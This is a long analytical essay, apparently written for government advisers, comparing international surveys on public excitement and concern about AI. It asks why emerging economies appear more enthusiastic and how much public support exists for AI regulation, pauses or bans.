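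An adviser can work out how much missing answers could matter by assuming first that none of the people who gave no answer hold a given view, and then that all of them do. In India 16% were mainly excited and 26% gave no answer, so the true share lies between 16% and 42%. In Canada it lies between 9% and 10%. The ranges don't overlap, so Indians were more often mainly excited than Canadians, whatever the people who gave no answer thought. For concern, the range is 19% to 45% in India and 39% to 41% in Britain. When ranges overlap like this, missing answers could have decided the comparison, so this method cannot rank the two countries.

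Some people who do answer know almost nothing about the subject. In Indonesia, 43% told Pew they had heard nothing at all about AI, but only 5% gave no answer when asked how it made them feel. So at least 38% of Indonesian adults said how they felt about AI just after saying they had never heard of it. They were presumably reacting to the interviewer's one-sentence description. Across the seven emerging economies that Ipsos also covers, the median share who had heard nothing was 30%, against 9% in the fifteen wealthy countries.

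These shares can change quickly. According to Pew figures reported by АПН, the proportion of Hungarians who had heard a lot about AI rose from 38% in 2025 to 49% in 2026. A comparison between two countries can shift in a year simply because more people in one of them have heard about AI.

### The same 22 countries in two surveys

Pew's 2025 survey and Ipsos's 2026 survey have 22 countries in common, so the list of countries can be held constant when comparing them. The World Bank classes seven of these as middle-income (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey) and the other fifteen as high-income. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists six countries that changed income group in July 2026, but none is among the 22, so the split is the same for both years.

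In Pew's data, the share of people mainly excited about AI is 10% in Brazil, 13% in Argentina and Mexico, 14% in Indonesia, 16% in India, 18% in South Africa and 19% in Turkey, so the median for these emerging economies is 14%. The median for the fifteen wealthy countries is 16%, with shares ranging from 9% in Canada to 29% in Israel. The mainly concerned shares in the emerging economies are 19%, 26%, 30%, 32%, 35%, 39% and 48%. Their median is 32%, compared with 35% for the wealthy countries. In the Ipsos data, the median excited share is about 65% for the emerging economies and 37% for the wealthy countries.

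| Median share | Seven emerging economies | Fifteen wealthy countries | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2026: excited | About 65% | About 37% | +28 |
| Pew 2025: mainly excited | 14% | 16% | -2 |
| Pew 2025: mainly concerned | 32% | 35% | -3 |
| Pew 2025: equally concerned and excited | 41% | 45% | -4 |
| Pew 2025: no answer | 6% | 2% | +4 |

Ipsos finds a 28-point gap in excitement, while Pew finds almost none. Seven countries is a small group, but Pew's result doesn't depend on any one of them. If any one is left out, the median share of people who are mainly excited stays between 13.5% and 15%.

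Ipsos interviewed people a year later than Pew. This would hardly matter in the United States, where Pew has asked its question every year since 2021. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026, and the share who were mainly excited fell from 10% to 9%. Opinion moved more in Britain and Germany, where excitement fell by 8 points in the Ipsos data. Some of the gap may therefore be new, but a change of that size would not account for 28 points. A fairer comparison would use Pew's 2026 round, which Lippert describes, because its interviews overlapped with those of Ipsos.

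Missing answers do not explain the difference either. Excluding people who gave no answer changes Pew's median shares of mainly excited and mainly concerned respondents by about two points at most. Even if every Indian respondent who gave no answer were mainly excited, the mainly excited share in India would be 42%, far below the 79% that Ipsos reports.

Pew's middle answer is a more likely explanation, since it includes people who would tell Ipsos they are excited. Adding them to the mainly excited, again among those who answered, gives medians of 66% in the emerging economies and 65% in the wealthy ones. The emerging figure is close to the one from Ipsos, but the wealthy figure is far above Ipsos's figure for wealthy countries. The gap between the two groups of countries would reappear only if many people in the middle in wealthy countries felt little excitement, as the Japanese figures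 suggest, or if the two surveys reached different kinds of people.

Yes-saying also cannot explain the gap in excitement if it inflates agreement with the two Ipsos statements equally. Nervousness hardly differs by income, so subtracting it from excitement leaves the gap almost unchanged. Yes-saying could still matter if people agree more readily with a pleasant statement than with an unpleasant one.

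The size of the gap between emerging and wealthy economies depends on how the survey is done. A speechwriter who says that people in emerging economies are more excited about AI should add that this finding comes from Ipsos, which surveyed better-connected people using agree-or-disagree statements. The two surveys differ in sample, wording and the scope for yes-saying, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most. Nor does it show that the Ipsos gap is false, because a forced choice can conceal a real difference.

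An experiment could separate the effects of wording, yes-saying and sampling. A pollster would draw national samples in two countries, such as Brazil and Canada, and randomly assign people in each to the Ipsos statements, the Pew question or reversed versions of the Ipsos statements. Comparing answers to the first two versions would measure the effect of wording, and the reversed statements would show how much people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If the original statements still gave a much smaller gap between the two countries than Ipsos reports, the sample would be the main cause. A government could pay to add these few questions to a regular survey before taking a public position on a cap.

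### Gallup's 2026 World Poll

Gallup's World Poll comes closest to solving this problem. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* explains that Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is asking about awareness of AI, its use and attitudes toward it in more than 140 countries in 2026. Microsoft sells AI, but Gallup has published how it tested the wording, so outsiders can judge it.

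In November and December 2025, local interviewers talked through draft questions with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom to learn how they understood each question and arrived at an answer. The participants included both AI users and non-users. When asked what AI meant to them, most participants described chatbots and left out tools such as search and business software. An abstract definition of AI confused people, so the final version lists common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country know.

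One draft question asked whether thinking about the future of AI made people "more hopeful or more worried". Participants discussed it readily but resisted choosing one. An Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us". Others wanted to answer separately for themselves and for other people, or for now and for later. Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on.

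This avoids forcing mixed feelings into one answer, but yes-or-no questions invite yes-saying just as statements do. A list of opposed feelings makes the habit easier to spot, because someone who says yes to everything stands out. Gallup also asks first whether people have heard of AI, and skips the attitude questions for those who haven't. It still asks them of people who have heard of AI but don't use it, because many of them gave reasoned answers in the interviews. It plans to monitor how well this group understands the questions.

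The first results, for 37 countries, came out in September 2026. Chalfant reports that in 25 of them, a majority of people who are aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives, and in 18 a majority expect it to be good for their country. Excluding people who are unaware of AI matters most in the places Gallup is best placed to reach. In Kenya, 48% of adults told Pew in 2025 that they had heard at least a little about AI. If 60% of them were hopeful, Gallup could report a clear majority that amounted to 29% of adults.

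*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future. Pew's 2025 data show a different pattern among individuals. In many countries, the people who had heard most about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. Both can be true, because a pattern across countries need not hold among the people within them. The Western figures therefore don't show that a country will turn against AI as its people use it more.

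## Explaining why emerging economies are more enthusiastic

Some of the gap in excitement comes from how Ipsos samples and questions people, but surveys that use other methods also find a gap. Kaiser's *Global Technology Climate* describes a study of more than 25,000 people in 25 countries by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, a German research organisation. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the researchers asked people what they expected from "new technologies" over the next five years and let them name the technologies themselves. People named AI most often, and those in countries with higher income per person were clearly less optimistic about new technologies.

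The cause of the gap matters to governments because it affects how voters would react to a pause or cap. People who like AI because they expect it to make their country richer may resent a limit, while people who are relaxed about AI because they trust their ministers may accept whatever they decide. Enthusiasm among people who have barely used AI could vanish in a year or two.

### Expected gains for the country

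Ipsos finds that excitement about AI is associated with the belief that AI will help the national economy, which 77% of people hold in China and 14% in Canada. In 2025 it cited Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia as examples of countries where both are high. The Melbourne and KPMG team (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) argues in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that AI may offer greater relative benefits to people in emerging economies, who then trust and use it to speed up economic progress. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions is more useful in a district with one doctor than in a city with hundreds.

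Differences in national income fit this account fairly well. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* compares Ipsos answers from Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index with income per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country below about $36,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, more people expected benefits than drawbacks. Most richer countries were more cautious, although Singapore was strongly optimistic.

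The expectation that AI will help a country's economy has little to do with how well placed that country is to profit. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), Americans were the most likely of 32 publics to think AI would make their country's economy worse, although American companies lead the field. General pessimism about the economy may matter more. *What is Work For?* (2026), which reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies, presents British views of AI as part of a wider economic pessimism. Enthusiasm for AI could also produce the economic expectation, rather than the reverse, since someone who enjoys AI products may assume that they are good for the economy.

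If expected growth is the main cause of enthusiasm for AI in emerging economies, voters there would judge a limit by its expected effect on growth. A strict cap would then be much harder to defend in Jakarta than a 60-day wait for a Californian laboratory. The enthusiasm could also fade if the promised growth went mainly to foreign companies.

### The wish for change

Ipsos also contrasts publics that want to protect their current position with publics that want to change it. People with secure jobs, pensions and professional qualifications can lose a lot from a disruptive technology, while people without them may see disruption as an opportunity.

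Kaiser's data on individuals, which include a standard psychological questionnaire on personal values, fit this idea. Career orientation, the importance people attach to professional success, predicted optimism about technology better than anything else measured, regardless of age, income or education. But the greater optimism of ambitious people would explain the gap between countries only if ambition were also more common in emerging economies.

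Some countries don't fit the explanation that people are more enthusiastic about AI when they want their country to have a different place in the world economy. Brazilians have much more reason to want this than Australians, but the two were about equally concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey. South Koreans and Israelis, who have a comfortable position to protect, were among the most excited.

Where the wish for change does drive enthusiasm, it is the biggest problem for supporters of a limit, because it makes people receptive to the worry that a freeze on AI development would lock in the current ranking of countries. A minister could not answer that worry by pointing out that today's chatbots would stay available, because the objection is about the country's future rank. Opposition should then be strongest among ambitious younger people, and it should weaken if the limit visibly holds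 back the United States and China.

### Trust in one's own government

People who trust officials to prevent the worst harms of AI can enjoy its benefits with less anxiety. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share was highest in India, at 89%, including 71% who had a lot of trust, and lowest in Greece, at 22%. It was 74% in Indonesia, 72% in Israel, 57% in Britain, 55% in South Korea and 36% in Brazil.

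In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group had this trust, compared with 16% of the concerned group. Countries where more people trust their country to regulate AI also tend to have fewer people who are mainly concerned. The correlation between the two shares in Pew's figures is about -0.51, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

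Trust cannot explain why emerging economies are more enthusiastic, because their people are no more trusting than those in wealthy countries. A median of 54% express trust in Pew's nine emerging economies, compared with 55% in the sixteen wealthy countries. Trust is far lower in Argentina (33%) and Brazil than in Germany (70%) and the Netherlands (68%). It may help to explain differences within each group, such as why Indians are less concerned than Brazilians, or Germans less than Italians. In India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey, however, Pew found no significant difference in trust between mainly excited and mainly concerned people.

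Part of this trust is approval of whoever is in power. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust the state to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted it to do so, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. A change of government could therefore change the national figure even if people's views of AI stayed the same.

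A trusting public gives its government more freedom to choose. If an Indian government said that a pause was necessary, most Indians would start by trusting its judgment. They might equally accept a decision to oppose the pause, or think a foreign limit is unnecessary because their own officials have AI under control. In Greece, by contrast, more people trusted the European Union (38%), the United States (37%) and even China (34%) to regulate AI than trusted their own country. A Greek minister might find an international limit easier to defend than a national one, if someone else enforced it.

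### Familiarity, age and education

In Pew's data, people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and within many countries, those who have heard more are more excited about it. Differences in awareness therefore tend to make the gap in enthusiasm between emerging economies and rich countries look smaller, and the gap might grow as more people in India and Kenya hear about AI. That forecast assumes that learning about AI makes people excited, but people who already like technology also read more about AI.

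A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, summarised by Economics Observatory, also found that workers in more developed countries expect less economic benefit from AI. One of its possible explanations is that long experience with information technology makes people more aware of the dangers. If so, enthusiasm in emerging economies would decline with use.

Gillespie and colleagues report that 80% of people in emerging economies use AI regularly and on purpose, compared with 58% in advanced economies. About half have had some AI training, versus a third in advanced economies, and three-quarters think they can use AI effectively, versus half. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% use AI at work in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

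Pew, whose interviewers also reached people who are offline, found far less familiarity with AI in India. The country probably has a connected minority that uses AI constantly and a majority that has barely heard of it. The minority would defend the tools it relies on, but most proposals to limit AI leave those tools alone. The majority has not yet formed a firm opinion.

Emerging economies also have younger populations, and younger people are generally less worried about AI. In Greece, 18% of adults under 35 were mainly concerned in Pew's survey, compared with 59% of those aged 50 and over. But the gap between emerging and advanced economies that Gillespie and colleagues found remains after controls for age and education, as does the gap Kaiser found in optimism about technology in general. Pew also found no significant age difference in concern in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria or Turkey,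 so their younger populations cannot explain why they are less worried. Based on education alone, we would expect the opposite pattern, because more educated people tend to be more positive about AI and wealthy countries have more of them.

If young populations were the cause, enthusiasm would decline only over decades, as those populations aged. But youth explains at most a small part of the enthusiasm, so an adviser should not count on it being that stable.

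### What regression studies of many countries find

A regression estimates how strongly two things go together while holding other measured things constant. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) ran several regressions on the 47 country averages from the Melbourne and KPMG survey. They used the International Monetary Fund's list of emerging economies, which includes some countries the World Bank counts as high-income, such as Poland. Average acceptance of AI was about 3.4 in the emerging economies and 2.9 in the advanced ones, a difference of 0.51 points.

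People in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI. Accounting for this with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy score, which runs from 0 to 10, cut the emerging economies' lead in acceptance by about a third. Also accounting for income per person, age, sex, education and AI literacy (knowledge, confidence and training) removed most of the rest.

| Measure | Lead of emerging economies, no controls | After adding democracy | After adding all controls |
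|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Trust in AI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque official decisions accept opaque machines more easily. The association held when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. Alternatively, people in authoritarian countries may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, even to a polling company.

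The lead disappears in the last column, but the factors controlled for didn't necessarily cause it. People who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to take a course in it and feel confident using it, so AI literacy may be a result of enthusiasm. If so, controlling for it removes part of what the regression was supposed to explain. The researchers warn that their findings are correlations and that 47 countries allow few controls. Their fullest model uses twelve predictors, or about four countries for each.

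Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, worked with individuals instead of national averages. They analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, whom interviewers had asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among the 33,803 who took a side, 57% were favourable. Sorting the countries by their people's values produced three groups without a simple ladder from poor to rich:

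- In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, 65.7% were favourable.
- In ten countries including Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru, 57.3% were.
- In ten mostly wealthy countries, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States, 61.0% were.

The best predictor of a favourable view of AI was a belief that science and technology make the world better. It was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. A person one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots was about 14 percentage points more likely to view AI favourably in the mostly wealthy group, and 8 points more likely in the middle group. Flanders and Nungsari found no positive effect in the group with Bangladesh and Indonesia, which was the most favourable of the three. General faith in science therefore explains differences among Swedes or Canadians much better than it explains Indonesians' optimism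 about AI.

They also trained a model on 23 countries at a time and used it to predict opinions in the country left out. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.65. It scored below 0.55 for Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, so relationships found elsewhere were of almost no use for predicting opinions there. Rice and Wu (2025) compared 20 economies in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*. According to Flanders and Nungsari's summary, Rice and Wu tested factors such as awareness, education, religiosity and trust in institutions, and mostly found small individual effects.

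Optimism about science could make people hostile to a limit on AI, if they see it as an attack on progress, or open to one. Flanders and Nungsari also found that people who are comfortable with experts making decisions tend to be more favourable to AI, and such people might listen if experts asked for a pause.

### The jobs puzzle

Ipsos found that 64% of workers in Thailand think AI is likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 14% in the Netherlands. Yet Thais are far more excited about AI than the Dutch. If people judged AI mainly by the threat to their own work, the Dutch would be more excited. The Thai and Dutch figures also don't fit the 31-country study's suggestion that fear of displacement matters more in rich countries because generative AI automates service tasks that are more common there.

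People may judge their own job prospects separately from their country's. A clerk in Bangkok can expect software to take over the filing and still hope for a better job in a growing economy, while a Dutch clerk with a permanent contract has more to lose but may think losing the job is unlikely. Pew found more pessimism in wealthy countries in 2026, but its question was about the number of jobs in the country, so the two results can both hold.

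Using AI could also make people both excited about it and more likely to expect it to replace them. Someone who uses AI every day at work knows how helpful it is and how much of the job it can already do. Regular use is more common among online respondents in emerging economies, so workers there would score high on both questions. The makeup of the panels would strengthen the effect, because office workers in big cities do more tasks that AI can take over than farmers do.

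General fear of job losses cannot explain why some publics are more optimistic about AI than others, because it is nearly universal. Kaiser reports that in almost all 25 countries most people expect new technologies to increase unemployment, and that most think the wealthy will benefit disproportionately. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) uses the Latinobarómetro, a long-running regional survey, to show that concern in Latin America about losing jobs to AI peaked sharply in 2018 and then stabilised.

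People who are excited about AI may still want their government to protect them from its effects. Thai workers who expect to lose their jobs might support rules on layoffs or a slower introduction of AI in offices. A minister could present a pause on frontier models as part of that protection, but the argument would be weak because companies could keep replacing clerks with existing models. If large layoffs came, worry could spread as quickly as it did in India in 2025.

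### Why comparing countries cannot settle the cause

With 25 countries, even a fairly strong correlation is imprecise. The correlation between trust in one's own country and concern about AI is -0.51. If the countries were a random draw from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.15 to -0.75, or from a weak relationship to a very strong one. Leaving out only India and Greece weakens the correlation to -0.35.

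The possible causes are also correlated. Compared with wealthy countries, emerging economies tend to have younger populations and less democratic governments, and their people have heard less about AI. Comparing 47 countries instead of 25 helps only a little, because countries that differ in one of these respects usually differ in the others. Separating the effects would require many poor, fully democratic countries with older populations, and there are few of them.

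Panel data, which come from questioning the same people repeatedly, would remove some of these problems. Each person is compared with themselves, so a steady habit of agreeing with statements cancels out. A panel that ran through an election could show whether supporters of the losing party became less excited about AI as they stopped trusting the government to regulate it. A panel could also show whether people's excitement rose before or after they took a training course. The Latinobarómetro interviews different people in each round, so it can track how common a fear is but not which people changed their minds.

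A randomized experiment would give stronger evidence. A pollster in Indonesia could give a random half of respondents a short forecast that AI will raise national income and the other half an unrelated text, then ask everyone the same questions about excitement and about a specific cap. If the forecast raises excitement and lowers support for the cap, expected growth affects both. If excitement rises but support for the cap doesn't change, the government has less reason to worry that public enthusiasm will weaken it. Reliably detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,600 people in each group, so the test needs a larger sample than most international surveys use per country.

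Reading a few sentences on a screen is a weak substitute for living through twenty years of rising incomes, and the effect may last only a few days, so the experiment could miss a cause that works slowly. Still, a campaign against a cap would use much the same messages, and both its organisers and the government would want to know whether telling people about lost growth changes their minds about the cap.

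## Finding out what people say about slowing AI down

How people feel about AI products is a poor predictor of whether they would accept restraints on AI development. The Spanish are among the most positive about AI in the West, and the British are among the most negative. Yet in late 2025, when the polling company YouGov asked people to choose between free development and effective regulation "even if this slows down the development of AI", 73% of Spaniards and 78% of Britons chose regulation.

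So the adviser has to find questions about restraint itself. They range from mild to strong, and it helps to sort them into a ladder:

- AI needs regulation.
- Some of the rules should be international.
- AI development is moving too fast.
- Companies should pause development of more advanced systems.
- Nobody should build superintelligence.

Someone can agree with the mildest statement and reject all the others, for instance if by regulation they mean a law against fake videos. There is also less evidence on the stronger statements. Researchers have asked about regulation in 47 countries, but nearly all the polls on a ban come from the United States.

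### Regulation, international rules and speed

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people think AI needs regulation, with majorities in almost all of the 47 countries. Only 43% think their country's existing laws are sufficient. People in emerging economies are more likely than those in advanced ones to think current regulation and safeguards are adequate. An Indian and a Canadian can therefore both want AI regulated, while only the Canadian thinks the government needs to do more. The 70% figure is therefore not evidence that people in India want new limits.

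People who support AI regulation may also want a kind that has little to do with slowing AI down. Gillespie and colleagues report that 87% want laws against misinformation made with AI, which a cap on training runs would not address. That is a higher share than want regulation in general.

YouGov's question is more demanding because it includes a trade-off. English, Posthofen and colleagues surveyed almost 25,000 people in 12 countries for the company, and a majority in every country preferred regulation, from 55% in Romania and 59% in Germany to 76% in Australia and 78% in Britain. Less than a quarter in each country preferred free development. All 12 countries are wealthy, though, so the study can't show whether Indonesians would make the same choice.

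Gillespie and colleagues found clear majorities for international rules in all 47 countries, including the enthusiastic ones. Their published findings don't break this down by income group, but a more general question in the insurance group AXA's *Future Risks Survey 2025* (2025) allows a comparison. Ipsos asked 23,000 people in 18 countries whether decisions about future risks would be most effective at the global, continental, national or city level. The median share choosing the global level was 57% in the seven emerging economies and 44% in the eleven wealthy ones. The share was 66% in Egypt, 63% in Mexico and 51% in Brazil, compared with 44% in Britain and 40% in the United States.

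Respondents had to pick one of four answers, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain the gap. But the question covers every kind of risk from climate change to terrorism, and people who chose the global level did not necessarily want strict rules. The result does suggest that a government in an emerging economy would not offend its public merely by taking AI to an international body.

Recent evidence on whether people think AI is moving too fast comes mainly from the United States. According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71% of Americans said in a May Economist/YouGov poll that AI development was too fast. The closest cross-national evidence is a question that AXA asked only people who had named AI among their five biggest risks. In 2023, 48% of them called the risk "rapidly emerging". People could give that answer without objecting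 to the pace, and the question left out everyone who wasn't worried enough to choose AI.

### The survey in which 70% wanted a break

The widest evidence on a pause also comes from AXA. In May and June 2023, Ipsos asked 19,016 adults in 15 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, whether they agreed that "there is a need for a break in AI and disruptive technologies research". AXA's *Future Risks Survey 2023* (2023) reports that 70% agreed, 23% totally and 47% somewhat.

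| Place | Income group | Agree on a break | Of which totally agree | Agree that technology creates more risks than it solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Emerging | 83% | 31% | 47% |
| China | Emerging | 79% | 22% | 57% |
| Australia | Wealthy | 76% | 25% | 54% |
| Hong Kong | Wealthy | 75% | 9% | 51% |
| United States | Wealthy | 74% | 28% | 49% |
| Britain | Wealthy | 73% | 21% | 49% |
| Spain | Wealthy | 73% | 23% | 47% |
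| Belgium | Wealthy | 69% | 23% | 47% |
| Morocco | Emerging | 69% | 26% | 59% |
| Italy | Wealthy | 68% | 18% | 47% |
| Nigeria | Emerging | 68% | 30% | 55% |
| France | Wealthy | 66% | 23% | 52% |
| Germany | Wealthy | 63% | 21% | 38% |
| Switzerland | Wealthy | 63% | 22% | 44% |
| Japan | Wealthy | 38% | 4% | 47% |

Japan is the only place without a majority. Everywhere else the figure is between 63% and 83%, a narrow range compared with the differences in excitement about AI that Ipsos finds.

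Press coverage was unclear about which groups most favored a pause. Insurance Journal reported that 64% of experts and 70% of the public wanted a break, "with Asia and the US most strongly favoring a pause", but the claim about Asia is true only of experts. In the full report, AXA (2023) gives 80% for experts in Asia, while Asia-Pacific had the lowest regional figure among the public, 67%, because of Japan. The report's figures for "America", 71% of experts and 75% of the public, cover the whole region, including Mexico and Colombia. In the United States itself, the figure for experts was 59%, below the average for all experts.

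Of the 3,226 "experts" who answered, 87% worked at AXA, many of them in sales, marketing or risk management. A reader of the news story could easily have concluded that the Asian public was especially keen on a pause, but the figure mostly describes insurance staff in cities such as Jakarta and Bangkok.

The question also covers two subjects at once, AI and disruptive technologies. Elsewhere in the survey, AXA gives quantum computing, 3D printing, nanotechnologies and the metaverse as examples of disruptive technologies. Somebody who wanted a break from the metaverse but had no view on AI could only agree or disagree with the whole statement. AXA also used an agree-or-disagree format, which encourages people to agree, and did not say how long the break would last, who would have to stop, or what anybody would give up.

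The setting may also have increased agreement. AXA sells insurance, and the rest of its questionnaire asked people to choose their top five dangers from a list of 25 and to rate the importance of insurers. There is no sign that AXA slanted the statement, but people who have just been thinking about pandemics and cyberattacks are probably more likely to agree that something should stop. Even so, the public ranked AI and big data only 11th among the 25 risks.

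AXA (2023) reported the result in stronger wording, saying in a press release that most experts and most of the public believe "AI research should be halted". Respondents had been asked about a break, which people expect to end, and not about a halt.

The survey's age is a further weakness. Ipsos did the interviews a few months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, when ChatGPT was new and many respondents had never used it. Repeating the question would show whether familiarity has made people more relaxed, but AXA seems to have dropped it. It does not appear in the AI chapter of AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), in the 2025 country slides, or in the Spanish slides on technology from AXA's *Encuesta de riesgos futuros* (2024). That is a loss, since the 2025 round added Brazil, Egypt, Turkey and Ireland. AI risk rose to seventh in the public's ranking that year, which suggests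 more worry but not necessarily more support for a pause.

The AXA result is good evidence that people in most countries are not put off by the idea of a break, but not that 70% would support any particular pause.

### Recent polls on pauses and bans

Most newer polls come from groups that want stricter rules. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter. After reading short definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI, 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. In addition, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built, while only 5% wanted development as fast as possible.

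The condition "until proven safe" makes it easy to say yes, because a person who says no seems to accept an unsafe technology. It also groups people who want a permanent ban with people who would lift the ban once they were satisfied, though the two would disagree over a real policy. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. If so, about half of the 64% want a permanent ban.

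In January 2025, the campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, commissioned a YouGov poll in Britain. Time magazine reported that 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI "smarter than" humans and that 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Support for a ban is about as high in Britain as in the United States, as the two countries' similar levels of concern would suggest.

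Continental Europe has less polling on slowing AI. The only figures here on a pause are AXA's old ones, which range from 63% in Germany to 73% in Spain. Social Europe, a magazine of political commentary, discusses a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven continental countries, and describes the public mood as a demand for rules rather than bans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of respondents were neutral or didn't know whether AI was good or bad, so a poll on a ban in those countries would partly record opinions people formed when they were asked.

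The case for banning superintelligence rests largely on the fear that it could wipe out humanity, and the number of people who express that fear also depends on how they are asked. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race. That summer, YouGov gave people in nine countries a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three. On average, 61% chose nuclear war, 40% climate change, 14% the bees dying out and 13% robots or AI. Part of the gap arises because the first poll covered only the US, where worry about AI is high, but many people who say they are concerned when asked about AI alone think other dangers are greater.

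### The gap in emerging economies

*AI Public Opinion Polling*, Ready Research's online collection of survey questions, suggests that few countries have been polled on slowing AI down. Its stored results from August 2025 include six questions about a six-month pause, asked in two countries, with average support of 59%. They also include five questions about a ban on superintelligence, all asked in one country, with average support of 63%.

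China is the only emerging economy with a poll about the 2023 letter. In April 2023, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Beijing, surveyed about 570 people in China. Roughly 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all very large experiments. More than 90% supported ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in products.

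Only weeks later, Ipsos found that 79% of Chinese respondents favoured AXA's vague break. The Beijing sample was small and made up of volunteers, so much of the contrast may come from who answered. Still, we would expect such a contrast if people like the idea of caution but hesitate when they see an actual proposal. It also fits the ladder, where support for rules is nearly unanimous and only a minority supports a pause.

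For governments behind the AI frontier, the evidence is AXA's figures for Mexico (83%), Morocco (69%) and Nigeria (68%), all from online panels. None of the polls described here asked the public in India, Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa whether they would support a pause or a ban. South Korea's public was not asked either, although the country is wealthy. AXA reports that 78% of its experts in South Korea and 82% in India wanted a break, but most of these experts are its own employees.

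Any minister or campaigner who claims that Brazilians oppose or support a pause is therefore guessing. Surveys of excitement about AI can't settle the question, as the Spanish figures illustrate.

### Whether enthusiasm predicts opposition

The AXA results fit poorly with the prediction that support for limits falls as excitement rises. If anything, they suggest the opposite. Median agreement with a break was 74% in the four emerging economies and 69% in the eleven wealthy places. China had the second-highest agreement, and Ipsos also found the most excitement there in 2026, at 83%. Ipsos ran both surveys on online panels. If both figures held for the same group of people, at least 62% of them would be excited about AI products and also want a break.

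Yes-saying could explain part of that result. As a rough check, only 47% of Mexicans agreed with AXA's other statement, that technology creates more risks than it solves, the same share as in Japan, Belgium, Italy and Spain. Mexicans were not agreeing with everything, so their 83% support for a break cannot be only politeness. If yes-saying added ten points to each emerging economy's figure, removing them would lower the median there to 64%, five points below the wealthy median. A gap that small, in either direction, is a weak basis for foreign policy.

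The same column of figures gives only weak support to a related idea, that people who think badly of technology are the ones who want to stop it. Across the 15 places, the correlation between agreement with the two statements is about 0.3. At least 36% of Mexicans wanted a break without agreeing that technology does more harm than good.

YouGov's results lean slightly toward the opposite conclusion. English and colleagues report opinions on both regulation and AI's effect on society for six countries. Support for regulation was higher where people judged the effect more negatively. The correlation between support and the balance of positive over negative views was about -0.5, but it weakens to about -0.2 without Romania, where people are positive about AI and support regulation least. Six countries are too few to settle the question, and these six include the ones that English and colleagues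 single out because their support for regulation is highest or lowest.

Japan and Germany fit neither view well. The Japanese are not very nervous or negative about technology, but they were the only public to reject AXA's break, by 62% to 38%. Germans are evenly split on AI, and their support for regulation in YouGov's polling and for the break is among the lower levels. Both countries have a reputation for caution about new technology. Perhaps people there trust existing rules to deal with it, or are wary of stopping research because their prosperity depends on engineering. The surveys don't show which.

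To learn whether people who are excited about AI are less supportive of limits than others in their country, a pollster has to ask the same people about both. The Future of Life Institute's US polling comes closest. It found that people who knew more about AI saw more benefits and more dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards, but knowing about AI isn't the same as being excited about it. The one new table I would pay for would show what share of Ipsos's respondents in India are excited about AI, split by whether they support a pause on systems more powerful than today's.

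### Naming a cost or a rival

People give up nothing by supporting a pause in a poll. Opponents of a real pause would talk about lost growth, delayed medicines and rivals who keep developing AI, so an adviser needs to know how much support would remain after people heard these arguments.

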